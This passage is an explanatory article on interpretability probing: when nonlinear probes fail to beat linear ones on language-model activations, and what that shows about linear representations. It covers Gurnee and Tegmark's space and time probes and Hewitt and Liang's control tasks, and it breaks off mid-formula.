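# What it means when nonlinear probes fail to outperform linear ones on model activations

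## Activations, probes and how two probes are compared

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing that input. To test whether a language model's activations reflect the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, for example, researchers collect activations for many inputs whose tense or truth they already know. They fit a probe to part of this data and test it on the rest. Most use a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Many then train a more flexible, nonlinear probe on the same data as a check. The two often score about the same, and researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property linearly. Whether that follows depends on what each probe can compute, how researchers fit it, and what "encodes linearly" means.

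### Activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a list of d numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that update them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses Meta's Llama-2 models, where d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

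Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The last term comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's list separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most probing studies take h from there. They often use the last token of the input, because in these models only that token can draw on the whole input. A thousand inputs then give a table with a thousand rows and d columns. The network stays frozen while the probe is fitted.

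### Linear probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties. The term "probe" and the linear version come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied image classifiers and put a separate probe at every layer, computing

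softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights, b a list of constants, and softmax a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities summing to one. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with one tiny reversal on the way. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier ones, since they compute everything from them. What improves with depth is how easily a weighted sum can get at the answer.

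For a yes/no property the formula shrinks to logistic regression:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The product w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d, one weight per entry. The probe answers "yes" when w·h + b is above zero. For a property that is a number, such as a year or a latitude, the prediction is simply ŷ = w·h + b, and the common way of fitting it is ridge regression, which picks the w and b that minimize

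Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ (w₁² + … + w_d²)

over the training examples. The left part measures error. The right part is a penalty on large weights, called regularization, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty matters because d is so large. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The training score is therefore of little use, so researchers report scores on a held-out test set, which they use neither to fit the probe nor to choose λ. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) probed vision-language models for the answers to medical questions, with at most 1,000 training examples, and chose λ by five-fold cross-validation. It split the training set into five parts, fitted the probe on four and scored it on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been used for scoring, and kept the λ that did best.

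For yes/no and multiple-choice properties the usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples the probe gets right. For numbers it is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time, and on held-out data the figure can drop below zero.

### Nonlinear probes, and a property no linear probe can read

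A nonlinear probe can also use products or thresholds of the entries of h. The standard choice is an MLP with one hidden layer:

f(h) = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each row of W₁ defines one hidden unit, which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero unless that sum is positive. With d = 4,096 and 256 hidden units, the number Gurnee and Tegmark used, such a probe has a little over a million parameters for a single output, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe.

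The smallest example of what a nonlinear probe can do that a linear one cannot uses two yes/no features. Let x₁ be +1 if a sentence is in the past tense and −1 if not, and let x₂ be +1 if its subject is plural and −1 if not. Suppose an activation has just these two entries, and the probe must predict whether they differ. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, describes it as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, an early kind of linear classifier, cannot compute.

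| x₁ | x₂ | Differ? | Linear score x₁ − x₂ − 1 | Product score −x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |
| +1 | −1 | yes | +1 (right) | +1 (right) |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −3 (wrong) | +1 (right) |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |

The linear rule in the table classifies three of the four corners correctly, and no linear rule can do better. A linear rule answers "yes" when its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is positive. To be right at all four corners, its scores would have to add up to a positive number over the two "yes" corners and to zero or less over the two "no" corners. But the weights cancel in both sums, so both equal 2b.

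A single product term is enough to separate the classes, as the last column shows. An MLP has no product terms, but two hidden units can replace one. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 2 when the features differ and 0 when they agree, so subtracting 1 gives the right sign at every corner.

A linear rule can classify three of the four corners correctly, but a fitted linear probe does worse. If the four corners are equally common, logistic regression sets all its weights to exactly zero and gives every sentence a probability of one half, because this minimizes its loss. Ridge regression on the same data has an R² of 0. Yet a linear probe can read each of the two features perfectly on its own. A claim that an activation is linearly readable therefore has to specify the property, since a linear probe can recover both tense and number but fail completely to recover whether they differ.

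### Why the nonlinear probe should never lose

An MLP probe can copy any linear probe exactly. The trick is an identity which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses to pass a number through a ReLU network unchanged:

ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a

If a is positive, the left term is a and the right term is zero. If a is negative, the left term is zero and the right term contributes −(−a), which is a. Now let a be the linear probe's output, w·h + b. The nonlinear probe reproduces this output if one hidden unit has the linear probe's weights and bias, a second has the same values with their signs flipped, the second unit's output is subtracted from the first's, and the remaining units are set to zero.

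Every linear probe is therefore also an MLP probe, so with unlimited data and perfect training, the best MLP probe scores at least as well as the best linear one. The difference between their scores, nonlinear minus linear, is the population gap. Researchers want to know this gap, but they measure the difference between two trained probes on a finite test set, which can be negative.

Nonlinear probes regularly do worse than linear ones, even when they could in principle copy them. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of spatial relations in an image-and-text model, included a baseline that represented each caption only by the words in it. On those word vectors, an MLP with two hidden layers did worse than logistic regression. Alain and Bengio had anticipated part of the difficulty. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is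 only locally best. When readers repeatedly suggested multi-layer probes, Alain and Bengio replied that these would give up convexity and that it was "premature" to start using them. A probe with a million parameters can also memorize its training examples, so some researchers report selectivity, which is the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on random ones.

### Linear decodability and linear features

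A property is linearly decodable at a layer when a linear probe predicts it well from that layer's activations. Equal scores from a linear and a nonlinear probe are not enough to show this, because both probes could be performing at chance.

A linear feature is a property that the network itself encodes along a direction, which is a fixed list of d numbers that the network adds to h in larger or smaller amounts as the property varies. A linear probe's success is weaker evidence than this definition requires, because the probe can succeed without any such direction, for example by adding up several other properties that tend to accompany the one being probed.

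The linear representation hypothesis is roughly the claim that networks encode concepts as linear features. According to Barez and colleagues, it implies that projecting h onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to h shifts the model's behavior accordingly. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite many counterexamples.

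Researchers agree only on the rough version of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that it means different things in different papers. The strong reading is that all features are linear directions, which a single circular representation of the days of the week would refute. The weak reading is that some features are, which is almost impossible to refute because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one property and one dataset at a time. They also propose separating the question of whether the property becomes linearly decodable, which is the only one a probe bears on, from the question of whether the model goes on to use it.

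The word "direction" is ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the offset between two groups of activations and the weights of a probe that tells them apart are different kinds of object, though both are lists of d numbers. If we double the first entry of every activation, the first entry of the offset also doubles, but the probe's first weight must halve to give the same readout. A probe's weights are therefore not necessarily the direction along which the network writes the property. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates two further readings. In one, a feature is a one-dimensional direction, while in the other, representations add and scale as features do, so a feature need not be one-dimensional.

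### What researchers find when they compare

A fair comparison gives both probes the same activations and the same split into training and test data. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) also matched the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. Matching these settings may be unfair to the MLP, since values that work well for a linear probe may work poorly for a larger one.

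Linear and nonlinear probes often have similar scores. In *MedProb*, logistic regression averaged 81.3% and 81.4% accuracy on two models, and an MLP averaged 80.9% and 81.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that the relevant clinical knowledge is "largely linearly separable". But on macro-F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as frequent ones, the MLP scored about 5 points lower on one model and 11 lower on the other. The MLP could have learned the same function as the linear probe, so the 11-point gap shows that it didn't use the activations as well as it could have. Its similar accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is linearly separable.

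Papers may treat linear and nonlinear probes as equal even when the nonlinear probe scores slightly higher. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that an MLP probe's AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than a linear probe's when predicting whether medical statements were true. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper still describes the signal as well approximated by a linear direction.

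MLP probes sometimes outperform linear ones, so the comparison can sometimes detect nonlinear structure. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model will succeed before it starts to answer. Linear and MLP probes did about equally well at predicting the difficulty that human test-takers experience. But when predicting the success of one model set to reason at length, the MLP probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe.

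There are several possible reasons why a test might detect no advantage for the nonlinear probe. The population gap may be close to zero, with a weighted sum already extracting all the information the activations contain about the property. The activations may contain nonlinear structure that this probe, trained in this way, could not find, or that it could have found with more examples. Noise in the activations or the labels may also have made a real difference too small for the test to detect. Only a near-zero population gap supports the usual conclusion, and even then, a property that a linear probe can read may not be one that the network itself encodes along a direction.

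## The argument from equal scores to a linear feature

Gurnee and Tegmark state the usual conclusion more openly than most. They wanted to know whether the Llama-2 models had learned where places are and when people lived, and they describe the models' representations of space and time as "linear, given that nonlinear probes do not perform better". Inferring linear representations from that probe result takes four steps, each with its own weak points.

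### What Gurnee and Tegmark measured

They assembled six datasets of names. Three cover places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three cover 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

They fed each name to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, saved the activation at the name's last token, and fitted ridge regression to predict the date or the latitude and longitude. They set the penalty λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each training example with a probe fitted to all the others. Scores rose through the first half of the layers, then leveled off, and larger models scored higher. Putting a question about location or date before the name made little difference, but putting ten random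 tokens there lowered the scores.

For the nonlinear comparison they took activations from 60% of the way through each model and trained an MLP with 256 hidden units. These are the held-out R² scores:

| Model | Probe | World | USA | NYC | Historical figures | Entertainment | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 7B | MLP | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
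| 13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 13B | MLP | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| 70B | MLP | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark call the MLP's improvement minimal. They take the table as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that these properties are linearly decodable. The second claim is much weaker, and a high linear score on held-out data is enough to establish it. The comparison with the MLP mainly supports the first claim.

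### The four steps

Suppose a linear probe and an MLP get about the same score on held-out data. The argument then goes:

1. Both measured scores are close to the best that each family of probes could reach on these activations.
2. So the population gap is close to zero.
3. So the property is a linear function of the activations, as far as it is predictable from them.
4. So the network encodes the property as a linear feature.

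Different objections apply to different steps.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The scores are close to the best reachable | The MLP misses structure that it could represent, or has too few examples and memorizes them |
| 2. The population gap is near zero | The MLP's poor training cancels out a real gap, or noise in a small test set hides it |
| 3. The property is a linear function of the activations | The score ignores curvature, or the activations contain the information in a form too complex for this MLP. In brain recordings, noise can also blur a curved relation until it looks straight |
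| 4. The network encodes a linear feature | The probe adds up other properties, or the activations are so rich that a linear probe can read almost anything from them. The network may also make no use of what the probe reads |

### From the measured gap to the population gap

The first two steps concern the relation between two trained probes and the best possible ones. Let a probe's shortfall be the best score its family could reach, minus the score the trained probe would get on an unlimited test set. A shortfall is never negative. A finite test set then adds some error of its own, in either direction. Subtracting the linear probe's score from the MLP's gives

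measured gap = population gap + shortfall of the linear probe − shortfall of the MLP + test-set error

If the population gap is 0.05, and the linear probe falls 0.01 short of its best possible score while the MLP falls 0.06 short of its own, the measured gap on a large test set is zero. The activations still contain nonlinear structure that could raise the score by 0.05. If the linear probe is badly fitted instead, the measured gap is too large.

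Learning theory has a standard account of where these terms come from. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) separates three kinds of error: approximation error, which comes from the limits of the function family; statistical error, which comes from the finite sample; and optimization error, which comes from training that fails to reach the lowest possible error on that sample. The population gap is a difference in approximation error, and the other two make up the shortfall. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that a larger family is commonly expected to have less approximation error but more error from estimating the function on limited data. If so, an MLP probe would have less approximation error than a linear probe but more estimation error, and the two differences could cancel.

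They need not cancel, however. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) breaks down the error of probes on frozen networks in the same way, and notes that larger neural networks sometimes reduce both kinds of error. An MLP probe's parameter count alone is therefore not enough to tell how far the probe fell short.

### Rereading the scores

The MLP scored higher than the linear probe in nine of Gurnee and Tegmark's eighteen comparisons and lower in the other nine, but the results differ a lot between datasets.

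On World places, the MLP scored higher than the linear probe with all three models. The gains were only 0.015 to 0.020 on scores near 0.9, but the linear probe had left just 9 to 12% of the variance unexplained. The MLP removed 13% of that remainder on the 7B model, 19% on the 13B model and 17% on the 70B model. The linear probe is good enough for drawing a map from the activations, but removing about a sixth of the remaining error is large enough to matter for the claim that latitude and longitude are linear functions of the activations as far as they are predictable at all.

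For headlines on the 7B model, by contrast, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe, 0.467 to 0.564. Since the population gap cannot be negative, the MLP's shortfall must have been about 0.10 or more. Test-set error is unlikely to explain a difference that large with 28,389 headlines in the dataset. Either training went wrong or there were too few examples for a probe with a million parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned the linear probe's penalty but describe no comparable tuning for the MLP.

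An MLP of the same design fell short by 0.10 on headlines, so we can't assume that it reached its full performance on World places, where the population gap may well be larger than the measured 0.015 to 0.020. The pattern across datasets also suggests that the MLP had too few training examples. It scored higher than the linear probe every time on World, the largest dataset, and lower every time on New York City, the smallest. This is only a hint, because the datasets differ in many ways besides size, but it would be easy to test by training both probes on random subsets of the World places.

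Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two probes perform equally well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that an MLP had a small average advantage over a linear probe across 16 combinations of model and writing style. In 15 of them, the MLP's score lay where the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped, and the paper concludes that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional signal. However, two probes tested on the same statements tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores can be much more certain than either score. A confidence interval for that difference would have been the right check, though it could still have left room for a gap that matters.

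Researchers also use the first two steps to argue that information is absent. If a linear probe scores poorly, the property might still be present in nonlinear form, so they try an MLP. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained MLP probes for this reason, after linear probes recovered much less geographic information from models trained on images alone than from models trained on images with text. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found that an MLP added little at the last layer of its image-and-text model, and concluded that the network had lost the spatial relation there. In the early layers, the same kind of MLP extracted more spatial information than the linear probe, so it could find at least some nonlinear structure. This makes its failure at the last layer more informative. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison lacks this check.

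### What a zero gap shows

Suppose the population gap really is zero. Whether the property is then a linear function of the activations depends on the score.

Under squared error it is. Let y be the label and m(h) the average label of all inputs that share the activation h, which is the best possible prediction. Let ℓ(h) be the best linear prediction, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

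E(y − ℓ)² = E(y − m)² + E(m − ℓ)²

The cross term disappears because the errors y − m average zero at every value of h. Dividing by the variance of the label, and using the fact that m and ℓ have the same average, gives

R²(m) − R²(ℓ) = Var(m − ℓ) / Var(y)

The gap in R² therefore equals the variance of the difference between the two predictions, divided by the label's variance. It is zero only if the best prediction and the best linear prediction agree on practically every activation in the data.

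A small gap in R² can correspond to a noticeable departure from linearity. By the same formula, the two predictions typically differ by the square root of the gap, measured in standard deviations of the label. A gap of 0.016 therefore means a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the latitudes in a dataset had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that would be about 3 degrees, or 350 kilometers.

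The formula compares the linear probe with the best possible prediction, while the experiment compares it with a particular family of MLPs. Even a perfectly trained MLP with 256 hidden units may be unable to represent m. A more flexible probe might represent it, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that when a probe can approximate any function, its success may reflect its own power more than the structure of the activations. The paper proposes using only probe families that stay the same under a linear change of coordinates in the activations. A researcher who finds no gap should name the family of nonlinear probes tested, because a different family might have found one.

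When probes are scored by accuracy, equal scores don't show that the feature is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation has a single entry h, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of "yes" is ½ + h³/2. This probability is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends. The most accurate rule is to answer "yes" when h is positive, which a linear probe can do, so the best linear and nonlinear probes both reach an accuracy of 62.5%. If the same probes predict the label as a number, the best nonlinear R² is 0.143 and the best linear R² is 0.120. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half each prediction falls, so it ignores any curvature that leaves the sides unchanged. Similarly, AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it ignores any curvature that leaves the order unchanged.

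### A study that found the opposite

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, also probed language models for the coordinates of places, and found that nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones. They used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both much smaller than Llama-2, and the advantage was larger for GPT-Neo. The advantage grew quickly as the probe got wider, then leveled off, and adding layers beyond the third made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Gurnee and Tegmark's result, but the two experiments differed in almost every way.

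| | Gurnee and Tegmark | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
| Places | Cities, landmarks, lakes, buildings | Cities in the 100 countries with the most cities listed |
| Input | The name alone | City and district, in a sentence about latitude and longitude |
| Activation | Last token of the name | Average over all tokens |
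| Linear probe | Ridge regression with a tuned penalty | Ordinary least squares, or gradient descent on distance |
| Nonlinear probe | One hidden layer of 256 units | Grid search over depth and width |
| Score | R² on one test set | Distance on the globe, in ten-fold cross-validation |

Some of these differences could change the population gap itself. Models may arrange places differently, and averaging over tokens may also matter. Chen and colleagues padded all inputs to the same length before averaging, and if the average included the padding, a short name contributed less than a long one. An MLP could partly correct for this, but a linear probe cannot divide by the length of the name.

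The choice of loss may matter most. Squared error on raw coordinates treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line. Chen and colleagues therefore trained probes to minimize distance on a sphere and compared linear and nonlinear probes by the same measure. Distance on a sphere is a curved function of latitude and longitude, so a nonlinear probe can score better by adapting its errors to the shape of the Earth. The formula for the R² gap does not apply to this loss, and a better score no longer directly shows that the coordinates are a nonlinear function of the activations.

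Other differences affect how far each probe falls short of its best possible score. The grid search gave the MLP a better chance of getting close to its best. The linear probe may have ended up further from its best, since it was fitted by gradient descent with no mention of a penalty. Both changes increase the measured gap, even if the population gap stays the same. The prompt is a less likely explanation, since explicit questions made little difference in Llama-2.

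The results are therefore compatible. They concern different models, and on World places Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP also outscored the linear probe every time. Chen and colleagues do rule out the general claim that nonlinear probes never improve on linear ones for language models' representations of space.

Training can also affect how well a linear probe works. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could read the coordinates of places from a language model's activations, but that its average error rose from 3.01 to 18.68 in a model trained on shortest routes. The paper suggests that nonlinear probes suit such a model better. A linear probe that predicted the distance between two places from both of their activations reached an R² of only 0.20. Distance is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, so a linear probe can fail to predict it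 even when it reads each coordinate well.

### Latitude without a latitude feature

The last step, from a linear function to a linear feature, can fail even if everything before it is right. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how. Suppose the network does not represent latitude at all, only which country a place is in, and that it does so by adding a separate direction v_c to the activation for each country c. If these directions are perpendicular and have length one, a probe with the weights

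w = Σ (average latitude of country c) × v_c

assigns France's average latitude to every French town and Kenya's to every Kenyan town. The probe is linear and may score very well. No MLP can beat it, because if the activations reveal only the country, the country's average is the best available prediction. The population gap is exactly zero, yet the network has no latitude feature. The geography comes from the labels used to fit the probe.

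Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the coordinates of each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's World dataset using only the average coordinates for its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The actual probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both, so country membership alone could account for its whole score.

That doesn't show that country membership does account for it. Barenholtz also subtracted from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. It would have fallen even if the activations had a genuine latitude direction, because nearly all the variation in latitude lies between countries and the subtraction left little to predict. The order of places within countries is more informative, since a network that represented only countries could not recover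 it. Within countries, the ordinary probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35, and a new probe fitted after the subtraction reached 0.55. The activations therefore contain some finer information about position, but it contributes very little to the overall score.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If the network represented countries by unrelated directions, a probe trained without France would have no weight for the French direction and could not place French towns. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of other places whose predictions land closer to the true location, which is 0.5 for random guesses. On the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. For boroughs of New York City, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. For historical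 figures, with one century left out at a time, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction on the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the network has learned some spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They also note that a hierarchy of yes/no features could produce the same result. For example, a feature shared by all Scandinavian places would help a probe locate Norway from what it had learned about Sweden.

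Larger holdouts remove more of these clues. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, probes on the language models Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B did worse than predicting the average coordinates of the held-out places. Leaving out blocks of death years still gave an R² of 0.19 on Llama-2-7B. The failure on continents counts against a straight axis for latitude or longitude across the whole globe. Country features are only one possible explanation, since a probe may also extrapolate badly from a curved map.

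There is some reason to expect a curved map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied what happens when the frequency with which two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places. They proved that simple word-embedding models then represent position as a set of waves of increasing frequency, and they found similar patterns in large language models. A linear probe can add up such waves to approximate a coordinate. For a position x between −1 and 1, the sum is

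x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A linear probe on the first five waves reaches an R² of 0.89, and one on the first fifty reaches 0.988, which leaves a nonlinear probe almost nothing to add. But as x increases, the activation follows a winding curve rather than a fixed direction, so x isn't a linear feature even though it can be linearly decoded to any desired accuracy. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) objects more generally that even random features permit a linear readout when there are enough of them.

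Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for evidence beyond probe scores. To check whether the probe was combining a separate latitude direction for each type of place, they left out whole types, such as natural landmarks, when training it. The proximity error on the 70B model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. They also found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction and whose outputs tracked location or date. Fixing the output of one such neuron in the 7B model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. This intervention provides evidence about what the network encodes and uses that comparing probes cannot provide.

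Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points. They expect the model to recover absolute position by adding up these points, much as a linear probe would. If so, the model would store the reference points as features and could compute latitude from its activations with a weighted sum.

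## Control tasks and selectivity

A large probe can score well either by finding a pattern in the activations that holds for new inputs or by memorizing which label goes with which word. Testing on new sentences does not always distinguish these, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize, and researchers still report this measure when they compare linear and nonlinear probes.

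### How to build a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to label each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. The control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the list of tags, but replaces the correct tags with random ones:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, using the frequencies of the real tags, so that common tags stay common.
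3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence around it.

If "dog" draws the preposition tag, it keeps that tag throughout the training and test data. The draws are independent, so knowing the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog". The probe has to identify the word from its activation and then produce the label it learned for that word. Its best expected accuracy is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

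Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, the links in a sentence's grammatical tree. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked", so the probe has to pick "barked" from the words in the sentence. In the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always pick the word itself, always pick the first word of the sentence, or always pick the last.

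The researcher then trains one probe on the real labels and another of the same kind on the control labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences. Their MLP probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the probe takes the activations of two words, and the simplest probe they tried was bilinear. It multiplies entries of one activation by entries of the other and takes a weighted sum of the products.

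They then looked for settings that gave high selectivity without much loss of accuracy. The last three columns show the probes with these settings.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Accuracy (tuned) | Control (tuned) | Selectivity (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
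| Tags | MLP, two layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Edges | MLP, one layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Edges | MLP, two layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tags, the linear probe and the MLPs differed in accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but the MLPs learned the random labels far better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's tiny advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity. On dependency edges, the MLPs were 3.3 and 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe before tuning. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about syntax in ELMo.

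The linear and MLP probes learned different functions, even though their tagging accuracy was nearly equal. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment". But in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detect plural endings and proper nouns separately and then combine them. If so, the MLPs combined features nonlinearly, but the errors this prevented and the errors it caused nearly canceled out in the overall accuracy.

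Some ways of restraining a probe raised selectivity much more than others. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tags, but it substantially reduced accuracy on edges. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights as ridge regression does, was effective at the right strength, especially on edges. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time but did little for the MLPs. On tags, it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early had little effect on tags but helped the MLPs somewhat on edges.

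### What selectivity can say about equal scores

Hewitt and Liang designed selectivity to check that a probe's high score did not come simply from memorization. They don't address why an MLP probe would score no higher than a linear one despite its extra capacity, but the design of the control task suggests part of an answer.

An MLP with high control accuracy has learned thousands of arbitrary pairs of words and labels, so it is unlikely to be too small to improve on a linear probe, and its training can't have failed completely. But it may still be unable to learn a nonlinear rule that generalizes. The control task only requires it to recognize words from the training data and recall their labels. To tell whether a sentence's tense and number features differ, it has to find both features and combine them in a way that also works for new words. An MLP could solve the control task almost perfectly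 and still do no better than chance at comparing the two features. Checking for this requires a positive control, which is a test on data known to contain nonlinear structure.

A control task therefore guards against false discoveries but not missed ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 MLP probes on language models. Most of the probes that learned something on the training data had only memorized it, and the control task kept the paper from counting them as discoveries. The paper acknowledges that a larger nonlinear probe might still find structure in the few cases where even the MLP found none.

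Choosing MLPs for their selectivity can even make them score about the same as linear probes. Hewitt and Liang's results on dependency edges contain an example, though they don't point it out. Before tuning, the one-layer MLP was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. After tuning, it was 0.5 points less accurate, because the bilinear probe had gained 2.0 points and the MLP had lost 1.8. A researcher who saw only the tuned versions might conclude that the MLP had no advantage. The two-layer MLP remained more accurate than the bilinear probe, but its lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8. A researcher looking for nonlinear structure should therefore also report the most accurate MLP, even if its selectivity is low.

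Comparing the selectivity of two probes is no substitute for comparing their accuracy. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. By the definition of selectivity, this difference equals

(MLP accuracy − linear accuracy) − (MLP control accuracy − linear control accuracy)

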